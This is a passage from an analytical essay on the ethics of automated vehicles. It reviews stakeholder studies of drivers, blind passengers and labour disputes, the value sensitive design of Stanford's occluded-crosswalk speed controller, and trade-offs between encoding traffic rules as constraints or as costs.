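| Developers | Safety, trust, mobility, transparency, traceability, sustainability |
| Maintainers | Simplicity, transparency, sustainability |
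| Control-room operators | Safety, trust, mobility, efficiency, simplicity, transparency, sustainability |

The table leaves out other traffic participants. The team was designing functions such as boarding, trip planning and health monitoring, and reasoned that people outside the vehicle matter mainly for the design of the driving software. That division is reasonable, but a vehicle that stops where a wheelchair user can board easily may block a cycle lane, and its opening door can hit a cyclist. The team mentions stopping places and door opening but leaves their effects on traffic to the driving software. Fairness is also missing from the table, perhaps because the people most likely to demand it were left out.

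The exercise did uncover conflicts that the earlier work on passengers' needs had not described. For example, preventing children from changing the destination serves their parents' interest in safety and trust but restricts the children's mobility and freedom. Video supervision of the cabin improves safety and transparency but reduces privacy. Graubohm and colleagues suggest letting each family adjust tracking and video through an app to suit its ranking of values. But a teenager and a parent may rank privacy very differently, and the parent will probably control the settings.

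The table shows what the Braunschweig team, a group of engineers, believed other people valued. The team made the lists without psychologists and had not yet interviewed representatives of each group, though it planned to. Its members acknowledge that designers' assumptions need checking through such interviews and that a commercial vehicle would need outside advice.

Experts can also favor one side by how they pose a question. For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 specialists, 12 from universities and six from industry, about a car stuck behind a cyclist at a double yellow line. The researchers told the specialists that the passenger had an important meeting and that the oncoming lane was empty. The only detail they gave about the cyclist was the speed, half that of the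 car.

Several experts thought the car should overtake, and only one, the only specialist in law, said outright that it should stay behind. Those who favored overtaking mentioned traffic flow, passengers' comfort, emissions and cyclists' stress at being followed closely. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because the researchers asked what the car would do, and only some of the experts also said what it should do. The researchers also recruited the experts through professional networks and referrals. They did not include cyclists as a group, so the experts were guessing at cyclists' preferences. A cyclist might well prefer that the car wait briefly rather than pass on a road with no visible safe passing zone.

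Companies also bring commercial interests. Waymo objected that a proposed Minneapolis ordinance went too far and would limit its ability to operate in the city. Its interest in operating there is legitimate, and it knows more about its cars than the council does. The Braunschweig table has no row for entrepreneurs and does not mention profit, but profit still influences the design when it is left off a list of values.

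Designers' consciences arguably deserve some weight. Friedman quotes the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote in 1972 that the individual computer scientist "can and must decide". An engineer who thinks a safety margin is too thin should say so even if no stakeholder has complained. But engineers may mistake their own habits for common sense, so it would help if they recorded which values came from the design team and which came from people outside it.

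### What drivers told researchers

Experts in an earlier Australian study had suggested that eliminating driving jobs could be good, because the work was "unsatisfying and potentially unhealthy", so long as drivers had other opportunities. *Moral and Social Ramifications of Autonomous Vehicles* (Dubljević, Ajmeri and colleagues, 2021) tested this and four other expert claims by interviewing people who drove for a living or for extra income.

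The team recruited nine drivers with flyers and paid each a $60 gift card. Four drove trucks and five drove for Uber or Lyft, and all but one were men. The interviews took place between December 2019 and March 2020 and lasted 30 to 70 minutes. The questions covered difficult moments on the road, whether self-driving technology was fair, and whether the drivers liked their work.

None of the nine drivers agreed that it would be better to eliminate their jobs. The truck drivers worried more about their livelihoods, while the Uber and Lyft drivers talked more about what passengers would lose, such as conversation and human judgment. Some drivers thought a human driver protected passengers from one another. One truck driver, called Christina in the paper, asked who would be accountable for the machines' mistakes. Another resented rules made by people "who have never been in the truck".

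Opinions varied. One Uber or Lyft driver could hardly wait for fully automated cars, and another called the work a great college job but "an unimaginable hell" as a full-time living for someone older. The drivers broadly agreed with the experts that automated vehicles would change transport and that employers should be open about what was coming. Dubljević and colleagues found no clear answer on retraining or on who should deal with job losses.

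The researchers defend the sample size by noting that six interviews usually bring out about 80% of the themes in a study of this kind. But they studied two rather different groups, and neither had six members. Interviews can show that drivers expected automated vehicles to have an effect, but not that the effect is "inevitable", as the researchers put it. Most drivers thought automation was at least ten years away, yet by October 2026 thousands of driverless taxis were working in American cities.

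The most serious gap is among the Uber and Lyft drivers, most of whom were students supplementing their income. Drivers who support a family on fares have much more to lose. One of them, Abdurshad Mohammed, told a Minneapolis hearing in September 2026 that his earnings paid for groceries, gas and rent. Dubljević and colleagues themselves call for studies of pedestrians, public transport users and people with limited mobility.

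### What blind and low-vision passengers want

For *Designing for Dignity while Driving*, Ma, Gomez and colleagues (2025) held six focus groups in Australia with 16 blind or low-vision people, who are among those who might gain most from automated vehicles. The participants were five women and 11 men, with an average age of 56. Each group rode for about 50 minutes in a people mover whose human driver kept silent to imitate an automated vehicle. They then discussed the ride and handled objects that illustrated different kinds of touch signal.

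Many participants relied on partners, children or support workers for lifts and disliked being a burden. They hoped an automated vehicle would help them find work or see their grandchildren more often. They were already used to trusting a driver they couldn't see, and one man said that "if we can't see the driver, it might as well be driverless".

A sighted designer could easily get some of their wishes wrong. Participants wanted to be consulted about detours and told why the car had braked suddenly, but they did not want a constant commentary. Two said that descriptions of things they could not see felt almost like mockery. An automatic door, which a sighted passenger might find convenient, could hit someone who expected it to be closed. Most participants preferred speech to touch signals.

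Participants' high initial trust may partly reflect the promotional Waymo video that the researchers played them before the ride. The researchers also excluded anyone under 18, anyone with a driving licence and anyone prone to severe motion sickness, and none of the participants had lost their sight recently. People still adjusting to sight loss might trust a car less or want more information from it. The participants spoke mainly as passengers, but they also have to cross roads among these vehicles, and a quiet car is hard to notice without sight.

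### When stakeholders organize

The interests of drivers and blind passengers conflicted at the Minneapolis hearing. The council was considering an ordinance that would make companies put a licensed driver in each automated vehicle as a monitor, paid at least the minimum wage (Rogelberg, 2026, *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos*). Several rideshare drivers feared for their jobs. Justin Salisbury, who is blind, said that drivers sometimes cancelled his rides suddenly and that he might choose an automated vehicle if he could. He added that poor transport keeps disabled people out of work, so the ordinance could affect their jobs as well as the drivers'.

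Paid monitors would preserve some driving work but make rides more expensive, which matters to people who cannot drive and have little money. MPR News reports that others at the hearing disagreed about safety. Some cited evidence that automated vehicles crash less than human drivers, while a Tesla owner said her car had tried to drive her into a ditch near roadworks. A public hearing brings in people whom researchers miss, but it attracts those with free time and strong views, and it doesn't measure how common each view is.

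Organized groups can sue and rally as well as testify. In California, the Teamsters union sued the state over new rules for self-driving trucks, which it says could eventually put around 400,000 people out of work (Bonk, 2026, *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks*). The union has an obvious interest in a high estimate. In Massachusetts, drivers' unions rallied against Waymo in October, and several groups warned a transportation committee about economic and safety risks (Petersen, 2026, *Drivers’ unions rally against Waymo*).

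Massachusetts drivers had already won a larger victory that spring. Citing the Boston Globe, Wilkins (2026) reports in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* that the governor's office dropped a provision that would have legalized driverless ride services after opposition from labor groups, including the App Drivers Union, which represents more than 70,000 gig workers. Mark Fagan, a transportation consultant who teaches at Harvard, called unions "a pretty substantial voting bloc". The drivers had a strong claim to be heard, but their numbers helped them at least as much. A child who walks to school may have more to lose from a badly programmed car but cannot vote.

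## Value sensitive design, from a named value to a tested requirement

Value sensitive design is a method for getting from a value, such as the safety of children walking to school, to a number, such as how fast a car may approach their crossing. Even a council that put the children's safety above everything else would still need someone to decide that speed.

### Three kinds of investigation

Batya Friedman of the University of Washington and her colleagues began developing the method in the 1990s for computer systems of all kinds. Friedman traces it to a 1992 paper and used the name as the title of a 1996 article. Engineers already judged systems by whether they were reliable, efficient and correct, and Friedman wanted them to consider human values as well. According to *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017), researchers have since applied the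 method to web browsers, implanted medical devices and much else. The survey describes 14 techniques that researchers invented or adapted for it.

Designers can do most of the conceptual investigation at a desk. They ask whom the technology affects, which values are at stake and what those values mean in this setting. In the empirical investigation, they study people through interviews, surveys, observation or experiments. In the technical investigation, they examine how an existing or proposed design supports or hinders those values.

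Each investigation can change the others. Suppose a team working on a car's approach to a crossing assumes that pedestrians want it to stop. Interviews might show that they mostly want to know early whether it will stop. A technical study might then show that braking sooner makes this clearer but holds up the traffic behind, so the team has to go back and ask what it owes those drivers. Friedman and colleagues, whose motto is "progress, not perfection", do not expect a final answer.

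Interviews also bring in wishes that designers have no duty to satisfy. The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits objected in 2011 that the method does not separate values from wishes. If most drivers in a survey say they value never having to wait at a crossing, a designer who just records the answer has treated a wish as a value. Friedman and colleagues now define values "with a focus on ethics and morality", which excludes some wishes but doesn't tell a designer which ones. The conceptual investigation offers a better reply, because it gives the team a chance to test each answer, for example by asking whether the drivers could defend it to a pedestrian. They could defend wanting to reach work in reasonable time, but not wanting never to wait. However, the method does not guarantee that a team will apply such a test.

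### From value to norm to requirement

The Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel devised a hierarchy that connects values to specifications. Values are at the top, norms are in the middle, and design requirements are at the bottom. Norms state what people should do or bring about for the sake of a value, and design requirements are precise enough to test. *Designing AI for Explainability and Verifiability* uses the hierarchy to discuss transparency, but it is easier to derive a numerical requirement from pedestrian safety.

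Suppose a parked van hides a crossing, and an approaching car cannot detect someone stepping out until it is 15 metres from where it should stop. The norm might be that the car must always be able to stop for anyone who could be behind the van. Assume the brakes take half a second to respond and then slow the car by a comfortable 2 metres per second every second. To meet this norm, the car can be travelling at no more than 6.8 metres per second (about 24 km/h) when the hidden area comes into view. At that speed, it travels 3.4 metres before the brakes act and 11.6 metres while slowing, a total of 15 metres.

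| Level | Content |
|---|---|
| Value | Safety of pedestrians |
| Norm | A car must be able to stop for anyone whom a parked vehicle might be hiding |
| Requirement | No faster than 6.8 metres per second at 15 metres from the stopping place |

Each level makes the one above it more specific and gives the reason for the one below. An engineer who later wants to relax the speed limit can therefore see what it is for.

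The steps down the hierarchy involve further value judgments. An engineer who accepts hard braking, at 5 metres per second every second, gets a limit of 10 metres per second (36 km/h) from the same value and norm. The car saves time, but its passengers lurch forward whenever somebody appears. An engineer who instead adopts the norm that any collision must be slow enough to survive could arrive at an even higher limit. Writing out the levels lets other people find these choices and object to them, though it doesn't settle them.

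Testers can check the requirement by measuring the car's speed at 15 metres on a few hundred approaches. A car could pass that test and still violate the norm, for example if its brakes work less well in the rain, so testers should also push a dummy out from behind a van.

### The Stanford crosswalk study

Engineers at Stanford University worked through a case of this kind, from naming the values to testing a real car. They first aimed to program ethics into automated vehicles, but at a workshop they held on the subject in June 2015, the philosopher Shannon Vallor told them they should look for ways to program ethically instead. J. Christian Gerdes, Sarah Thornton and Jason Millar recall her advice in a chapter of *Road Vehicle Automation 6*, edited by Meyer and Beiker (2019), and argue that the effect of automated vehicles on society will depend on a vast number of seemingly small engineering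 decisions.

Thornton describes the study in *Four Perspectives on What Matters for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, Evans and colleagues, 2019). An illegally parked van hides part of a marked crossing on a two-lane road. The car already has a clear path around the van, so its software only has to choose a speed. The team listed the stakeholders as the automated vehicle, its occupants, the pedestrian who might cross, the authority behind the traffic laws, and the parked vehicle. It left cyclists and bystanders for later rounds.

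The list is odd because it includes two vehicles, which cannot value anything. It also omits the drivers behind, although Gerdes, Thornton and Millar point out in their chapter that an overcautious car delays these drivers and may tempt some to overtake. Friedman asks designers to give reasons for leaving people out, and Thornton's only reason is that this was a first attempt.

The team named eight values or pairs of values and grouped them under three terms. A computer can calculate each term from the car's speed (v), its distance from the crossing (d) and whether someone is crossing:

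| Term | Values it represents | Reward or penalty | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and legality | Safety, legality, care and respect for others, respect for authority, fairness and reciprocity | −w₁ × v² ÷ (d + ε), plus a further penalty w₂ at the crossing itself | Someone is crossing |
| Efficiency | Mobility, individual autonomy | +w₃ × v | Nobody is crossing |
| Smoothness | Trust and transparency, along with comfort | −w₄ × (change in v)² | Always |

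The w's are weights, as in a cost function, but here the planner looks for the highest total, not the lowest. The small number ε keeps the penalty finite when the distance is zero. The safety formula makes physical sense because a car that must stop within a distance d has to brake at a rate of v² ÷ 2d, so the penalty grows roughly in proportion to how hard the car would have to brake.

Some of the groupings add little to the formula. Fairness and reciprocity, for example, appear only as a penalty for driving fast towards someone who is crossing. Safety alone would justify that penalty, so the formula would have been the same if the team had never mentioned fairness.

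### Choosing a speed without seeing the pedestrian

The car cannot see whether someone is behind the van, so the team modeled the car's approach as a partially observable Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of a series of choices with partly random results. Engineers list the situations the car could be in, the actions it could take in each, and the probability that each action leads to each new situation, then assign rewards and penalties. A computer then calculates a policy, which gives the action with the highest expected total reward for every situation. Because that total covers the whole approach, the policy may slow the car now to avoid a large penalty later.

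"Partially observable" means that the sensors do not fully reveal which situation the car is in. The software therefore stores a probability for each possibility and updates it with each sensor reading. Suppose it starts with a 20% probability that someone is crossing, and the sensors then detect nobody. The probability falls only to about 18% if the van hides so much that the sensors would miss a pedestrian nine times in ten, but to about 2% if they would miss a pedestrian one time in ten.

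Solving such problems exactly takes a great deal of computing, so the team used an approximation known as QMDP, which assumes that all uncertainty will disappear after the next step. This lets engineers compute the whole policy and inspect it before it goes into a car. But QMDP assigns no value to revealing more of the scene, so a QMDP policy would never edge forward just to see around a van, as a human driver might.

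A simplified example shows how much depends on the weights. Suppose the car is 20 metres from the crossing, the probability that someone is crossing is 20%, w₁ is 5 and w₃ is 1. If we consider only the next instant and ignore smoothness and ε, the expected reward is 0.8 × v − 0.2 × 5 × v² ÷ 20, which is highest at 8 metres per second. If an engineer doubles w₁, the best speed drops to 4 metres per second, even though the probability that someone is crossing is still 20%.

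Critics complain that value sensitive design lacks a moral theory that could rank values and justify the weight given to each. *Imaginative Value Sensitive Design* notes that the method requires designers to consult the philosophical literature on how to weigh values, but philosophers disagree too. Some would weigh the total time saved by thousands of passengers against the occasional injury. Others would limit the risk first, because they think no amount of saved time justifies a serious risk to a pedestrian. Both groups would probably reject a car that passes the van at full speed, and a team can use such agreement to rule out many bad designs. But the critics are right that the method gives little guidance for choosing among the rest.

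### Testing the policy

*Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk* (Thornton, 2018) describes an early simulation of a similar scene with simpler rewards. The car gained 100 points for reaching the end of its path, lost 50 for failing to yield to a pedestrian and lost 5 for exceeding 6 metres per second when it could not see one. For comparison, Thornton simulated a simple controller that slowed the car according to how much of the road its sensors could not see. With a pedestrian hidden behind the parked vehicle, the car under this controller slowed at first, then sped up and narrowly missed the pedestrian.

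The car using the decision process, by contrast, slowed to about 2 metres per second and got so close to the back of the parked vehicle that it could no longer steer around it. Thornton judged the car too conservative, but the rewards were not solely responsible. The steering program planned a shorter distance ahead at lower speeds, so at that speed it could not find a way past.

The team then tested a version with the three reward terms on an automated Ford Fusion on a closed course (Thornton, Lewis and colleagues, 2018, *Value Sensitive Design for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning*). This time the comparison controller held a set speed until it detected a pedestrian and then braked steadily. The new policy slowed the car before any pedestrian appeared, as a careful driver would. Its acceleration was still jerky, and Thornton listed smoothness among the needed improvements.

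The study shows that engineers can trace each term in a working speed controller back to a value they have named. But the comparison controller was deliberately simple, so beating it proves little. The test also did not compare two ways of designing a car, and an engineer who had never heard of value sensitive design could also have penalized fast approaches to hidden crossings. The empirical part of the study measured the car, whereas Friedman's empirical investigations are mainly about people. Thornton describes the method as modified, and her account mentions no interviews with pedestrians.

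### What changed in the second iteration

Thornton's doctoral thesis, *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations* (2018), presents two iterations of the crossing design, both of which she tested on a real car. In *A Hybrid Control Design for Autonomous Vehicles at Uncontrolled Intersections*, Kapania, Govindarajan and colleagues (2019) describe a model from the thesis that differs from the first iteration in three ways. They do not say which iteration the model comes from, but it is probably the second, because the changes directly address the first one's weaknesses.

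The later model has separate terms for legality and safety. Thornton had merged them because obeying California law and driving safely were much the same at this crossing. Elsewhere they can differ. Kapania and colleagues note that a car in California must take account of a pedestrian anywhere on the crossing, while a car in Louisiana must do so only for a pedestrian on its half of the road. A pedestrian who has already passed the car may be safe from it yet still have the legal right of way.

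The later model also tracks the car's previous acceleration, so it can penalize abrupt changes in acceleration, which passengers feel as jerks. The first iteration penalized only changes in speed. The later model also records whether the pedestrian is distracted, walking or stopped. To show why this might help, Gerdes, Thornton and Millar include a photograph of a man standing beside a crossing and looking at a device. Even from close up, it is hard to tell whether he means to cross.

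Kapania's team, which included Gerdes, compared this model with its own controller, which has four modes: drive normally, yield, brake hard and speed up. The team ran 750 simulated crossings with each, on a road with no parked van and a speed limit of 4.5 metres per second. Both kept a safe distance from the pedestrian every time. Thornton's model often slowed the car when the pedestrian was waiting for it to pass, because there was always some chance that the pedestrian would step out. The four-mode controller kept going. But when pedestrians stepped out five or six seconds ahead of the car, Thornton's model braked earlier and more gently.

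Kapania and colleagues conclude that their controller is more efficient, but they fixed the pedestrian's posture as "stopped" in Thornton's model, so the comparison could not show whether information about posture helps. Their idea of efficiency is also a value judgment. One of their requirements is that the car not yield until the pedestrian starts to cross. This saves time for the car's passengers and the traffic behind, but a pedestrian who has been waiting at the kerb might prefer the car that slows down.

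Their smoothness requirement limits braking to 2 metres per second squared in normal conditions. In a test, the team drove a real Hyundai towards a simulated pedestrian who stepped out 2.5 seconds ahead of it. The car braked at 5 metres per second squared and stopped nearly 2.5 metres past its target. The target was 5 metres before the crossing, so the car still stopped short of the crossing. Collision avoidance overrode the smoothness limit, as the team intended.

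### Verification and explanation

Because even 1,500 simulated crossings are only a sample, Kapania and colleagues plan to use formal verification, a mathematical proof that software obeys a rule in every situation its model covers. In *Designing AI for Explainability and Verifiability*, Umbrello and Yampolskiy propose combining this technique with value sensitive design.

One approach describes the vehicle's decisions in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. A belief is what the software has recorded about the car's surroundings, a desire is a goal such as reaching the destination, and an intention is the plan the software has adopted. A rule might forbid the software to adopt a plan to accelerate while its records show somebody on the crossing. An engineer could prove that the code always obeys this rule.

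The proof would cover the controller's code but not the whole vehicle, as Umbrello and Yampolskiy acknowledge. If the sensors miss a pedestrian, the records show an empty crossing and the car can accelerate without breaking the rule. A team that values pedestrian safety therefore also needs a requirement that limits how often the sensors miss someone.

Umbrello and Yampolskiy add that an explanation must suit the person who receives it. An engineer investigating a near miss might want the stored probabilities and the size of each penalty at every moment. The pedestrian wants to know why the car kept coming, and "The van hid you until the car was too close to stop" would answer that. The engineer could also learn from this answer that the car was going too fast.

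### The 2020 engineers' workshop

Most engineers can't spend years on one crossing, as the Stanford team could. This became a practical problem in 2016, when the US regulator NHTSA asked developers to explain how they had dealt with ethical considerations. Some manufacturers replied that they had no engineering procedure for this, and the regulator dropped the request a year later. In *A Framework for Addressing Ethical Considerations in the Engineering of Automated Vehicles*, Millar, Paz and colleagues (2020) try to supply one. They argue that value sensitive design is too open-ended for engineers, who want an efficient, reliable and consistent process, and they condense it into a four-hour workshop.

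After seven trial runs, five of them at a large technology firm, the team held a workshop at Stanford for 16 people, most of them engineers, from companies linked to the automated vehicle industry. Participants had to decide what a car should do when it is 100 feet from a crossing, traveling at the speed limit of 25 miles an hour, and a pedestrian at the edge has a 20% chance of stepping out. The organizers supplied the relevant California law, stopping distances and injury curves.

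The car could stop in 100 feet by braking at about 2 metres per second squared, which is comfortable. If it waits one second to see what the pedestrian does, it will have to brake at about 3.2. But four times out of five the pedestrian will not step out, and braking early will delay the passengers and the traffic behind unnecessarily.

The participants tried the task for 15 minutes before learning the method. They then listed stakeholders, aiming for at least 20 in five minutes, chose three to five of them and wrote down their goals and values. Next they completed a template sentence saying which two values conflict and why. They could resolve a conflict by a tradeoff, which satisfies one value at the expense of the other, by a compromise, which partly satisfies both, or by dissolving it. At the crossing, a car that always stops makes a tradeoff, and one that slows down makes a compromise.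 According to Millar and colleagues, a pedestrian bridge would dissolve the conflict because nobody has to wait. Whether it does depends on who is crossing, since someone with a heavy suitcase may feel that the stairs limit their mobility.

A third objection to value sensitive design is that people can demand more than any one design can deliver, especially when the list of stakeholders is long. Umbrello and Yampolskiy call this moral overload. Gerdes, Thornton and Millar give the example of trucks that follow one another closely to save fuel. The gap between the trucks affects fuel use, the risk of a collision, how much a driver can see and whether other cars can get through to an exit. No gap is best for all of these. They suggest setting a safe gap first and then saving as much fuel as that gap allows.

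Engineers can sometimes resolve overload by changing the technology. A roadside camera could detect whether anyone was behind the parked van and signal approaching cars, so they could keep their speed when the crossing was empty. But it would also film everyone who crossed, replacing the conflict between safety and mobility with one between safety and privacy. Where no technical change resolves the conflict, the design cannot meet every demand, but the method can show people which of their demands went unmet.

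Millar and colleagues present the workshop as evidence that engineers can use their framework. The evidence is limited because the study had no comparison group that spent the same four hours on the problem without the framework. Participants might have produced better ideas in the afternoon because they had been thinking about crossings since that morning. The engineers also had to guess what pedestrians value, as the Braunschweig team had done with its passengers.

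Companies that want a more formal process can follow an international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000. The engineering association IEEE published it as IEEE 7000 in 2021, and ISO and IEC adopted it in 2022. The standard describes how a team should gather stakeholders' values, rank them and turn them into requirements, with records that link each requirement to a value. It does not set specific limits, such as how fast a car may approach a crossing. Following the process carefully makes neglect less likely, but a company could still choose a bad limit.

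### Watching for conflicts after deployment

Stakeholders may find it hard to say in advance what they will mind, so *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette and colleagues, 2025) proposes showing them simulated conflicts instead of relying only on interviews or ready-made lists of values. Designers start with rough, conservative guesses about what each party values. They then build a simple model of how the parties interact, including each one's goals, beliefs and possible actions, and have a computer search it for conflicts. In the formal theory the paper uses, a conflict exists when no available course of action clearly serves an agent's goals better than the others, given what the agent believes. The designers show these conflicts to the stakeholders, correct their guesses and repeat the search.

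Rakow and colleagues illustrate this with cyclists who feel intimidated by cars that pass legally but too close. The designers would first model a car that gives little weight to cyclists' comfort, so that the search finds many uncomfortable scenes. They would then vary the light and the road surface and ask cyclists what bothers them. Cyclists might mention noise or splashing water, which a designer would not find in a rule about passing distance.

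The results would go into what the researchers call a value-aligned operational design domain. An ordinary operational design domain lists the conditions in which a vehicle can drive safely, such as certain roads and weather. The value-aligned version also ranks the vehicle's goals in those conditions and specifies when the vehicle should hand a decision to somebody else.

Because designers will miss some conflicts, Rakow and colleagues also want monitoring after deployment. The vehicle would record its own state and its surroundings, and people could report conduct they objected to, at the time or later. Engineers would compare each report with the records to find which goals had clashed. Such a system might have helped Waymo trace its school-bus fault sooner. But engineers must decide beforehand what to record. If they did not think of splashing water, the records may not show whether the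 road was wet, leaving engineers unable to explain the cyclist's complaint.

Turning a value into a measurable goal can also distort it. Rakow and colleagues suggest, as one possible measure, that a vehicle might put the environment ahead of driving efficiency for more than half the distance it travels. A proportion like that may suit fuel use, but it would be absurd for safety at crossings, where a car must protect pedestrians every time. The proposal is still mostly a plan, and Rakow and colleagues list many open problems, including how to define when a vehicle is aligned with a value at all.

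### Use in commercial vehicles

No company appears to have publicly documented using value sensitive design to develop a commercial automated vehicle. Daimler and Ford supported the Stanford research and took part in the team's workshops, and Hyundai supported the work of Kapania and colleagues. This shows carmakers' interest but doesn't establish that the method influenced any car they sold. Some companies may use parts of the method privately, since any careful developer considers who might get hurt.

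The move to end-to-end learning makes the Stanford version harder to copy, because a large neural network may have no separate weight for pedestrian safety that an engineer could trace to a value. But the hierarchy is still usable. Testers can measure whether a car is going faster than 6.8 metres per second at 15 metres from a hidden crossing, and the test is the same if the car's speed comes from a formula or from training data.

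## Programming ethics as rules, costs or learned judgments

Ethical programming aims at a moral standard that applies wherever the vehicle is, whereas a limit of 6.8 metres per second near a hidden crossing covers one kind of scene. Engineers can write the standard as rules, by turning duties into constraints, or as costs, by scoring outcomes in the cost function. They can also train the system to infer a standard from examples of what people do or approve of.

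In *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, Gerdes and Thornton (2016) match rules, programmed as constraints, with deontology, which holds that some acts are forbidden or required whatever their results. They match cost functions with the rival school of consequentialism, which judges acts by their results. The match is loose, because a cost function can also penalize crossing a line on an empty road, which harms nobody. But it gives engineers and philosophers a way to discuss the same software.

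### The double yellow line

Engineers at Stanford tested on a real car how much the choice between a rule and a cost matters. In the experiment of Thornton, Pan and colleagues (2017), in *Incorporating Ethical Considerations Into Automated Vehicle Control*, an obstacle partly blocks the car's lane, and a double yellow line forbids it to cross into the other one. Thornton lists three things the car's steering program weighs: following the intended path, avoiding obstacles and obeying traffic law. New Atlas' *Should autonomous vehicles be programmed to break the law?* describes the resulting behaviors:

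| How the software treats the lane law | What the car does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| As a hard constraint | Stops behind the obstacle | The car is stuck and blocks the lane |
| As a cost to keep as low as possible | Crosses the line slightly and passes very close | Uncomfortable for the passenger, with little margin for error |
| As a cost that a safer gap can outweigh | Moves well into the other lane and passes wide | Breaks the law by more, and needs a clear oncoming lane |

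Passing close to an obstacle can be worse than either stopping or passing wide, even though it seems like a compromise between them. Gulf News' *Erecting the ethics barrier for autonomous driving* describes a run in which sawhorses and traffic cones stood in for a road crew at a manhole. The car veered at the last moment and nearly hit the cones, leaving its passenger slightly shaken. With a real crew there, it would also have broken the law and endangered the workers.

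The experiment shows that the encoding changes what the car does, but it doesn't show which encoding is right. In 2016, Gerdes and Thornton favored treating collision avoidance as a constraint and traffic laws as costs, because human drivers treat many traffic laws as costs. For example, drivers so often roll through four-way stops that Google's early cars had trouble there, because they waited for the others to stop. Gerdes later took a stricter view in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self Driving Cars*, where he says that a car should break the law only when necessary to avoid a collision. That would let a car cross the line to avoid hitting a bicycle, but not to get past a parked van, unless the local law makes an exception for obstructions.

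### When rules conflict

Computers apply rules literally. In *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, which first appeared in 2014, the transport researcher Goodall gives the example of a car programmed never to harm a human. It might not brake before a crash, because braking would give its passengers whiplash first.

Gerdes and Thornton avoid this problem by writing rules about collisions, which a car can detect more easily than harm. Their car must not hit a pedestrian or cyclist. It must not hit another vehicle, unless that is the only way to avoid hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. It must not hit any other object, unless one of the higher rules requires it. The car needs only a rough classification of what is ahead to apply these rules, but they can produce odd results. A car that follows them strictly would crash into an occupied car at speed rather than brush a pedestrian's sleeve with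 its mirror. Gerdes and Thornton accept some bad outcomes like this in return for clarity, because unavoidable collisions should be very rare.

Rules can also leave the car with no permitted action. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second when a child runs out 5 metres ahead, with a truck coming the other way and a wall on the near side. Even braking at 8 metres per second squared, the car needs more than 6 metres to stop. Every path breaks a constraint, so the planner's mathematical problem has no solution, even though the car still has to act.

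The usual remedy is a soft constraint. Instead of requiring a gap of at least 1 metre, engineers require a gap of at least 1 − s metres, where s is zero or more, and add a very large penalty for each unit of s. The planner keeps s at zero when the car can maintain the full gap, and otherwise makes s as small as possible. Engineers rank duties by giving the more important ones larger penalties. This works, but it turns rules into costs in the emergencies where people most want to know what the rules are. The penalties are also hard to set. If one is too small, the planner will break the rule for convenience. Gerdes and Thornton warn that if some penalties are much larger than others, the calculation can become unstable and produce abrupt or extreme steering.

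Ranking rules by strict priority avoids the need for huge penalties, because the planner compares paths on the most important rule first and looks at the next rule only to break a tie. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) ranks driving rules this way and shows how much depends on their wording. In one simulation, two vehicles suddenly appear about 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 9.5 metres per second. One is in the car's own lane, facing the wrong way, and the other is driving correctly in the opposite lane. When the top rule penalizes the speed of any collision, the car swerves and hits the correctly driven vehicle, because swerving gives it more distance to slow down and makes the crash gentler. Under a different collision rule, the car stays in its lane and hits the vehicle that is driving the wrong way.

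Strict priority has its own flaw, because a tiny difference on the top rule outweighs any difference lower down. If the top rule is to minimize collision risk, the planner will choose a path with a risk of 1.0 in ten million over one with a risk of 1.1 in ten million, even if the safer path adds half an hour to the journey. Such a car would never even set off, since driving is always riskier than staying parked. Engineers can tell the planner to treat all risks below some threshold as equal, but somebody has to set that threshold by judging how much danger a journey is worth.

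### When costs add up

A cost function always produces an answer, but it may let enough small conveniences outweigh a serious harm. Suppose it assigns a cost of 1 to each second of a passenger's delay and 10 million to a serious injury to a cyclist, and passing close carries a one-in-a-million chance of such an injury. The expected cost of the injury is then 10. If passing saves each passenger eight seconds, a car with one passenger stays behind the cyclist, but a car with two passes because the combined saving is 16. The danger to the cyclist from a close pass is the same however many passengers the car carries. Over a million passes with two passengers, the passengers save about 185 days in total and, on average, one cyclist is seriously hurt. Raising the penalty for an injury only increases the number of passengers needed to outweigh it.

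Total deaths can also fall while one group's deaths rise. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes a hypothetical in which automated vehicles halve road deaths but double pedestrian deaths. In a city with 100 road deaths a year, 20 of them pedestrians, that would mean 50 deaths, 40 of them pedestrians. A planner that minimized total deaths would count this as a success, even though most pedestrians would disagree.

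Gerdes and Thornton discuss another of Goodall's examples, in which a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. If the car minimizes expected injury, it will hit the rider with the helmet, who is more likely to survive. Riders would then have a reason not to wear helmets. Scoring each crash separately misses this effect, which depends on how riders respond to the policy. Gerdes and Thornton add that sensors give too little information for such fine calculations.

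Philosophy offers only loose guidance on the weights. Gerdes and Thornton suggest using virtue ethics to choose them, where the right action is what a person of good character would do in a given role. An automated ambulance might leave pedestrians a wider margin, and an automated taxi might give more weight to its passengers' comfort. An engineer can use this approach to decide which weights to raise, but not by how much.

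Combining rules and costs works better than using either alone. Goodall cites a model from radiation protection, in which any exposure must be justified, total exposure should be kept low and no individual may receive more than a fixed dose. For the cyclist, this would mean limiting the risk that a car may impose on her, however many passengers would save time, and using costs to choose among the paths that stay within the limit. Someone would still have to set that limit. Planning software from the Technical University of Munich goes further and scores how risk is divided among everyone on the road.

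### Where the values sit in a system trained end to end

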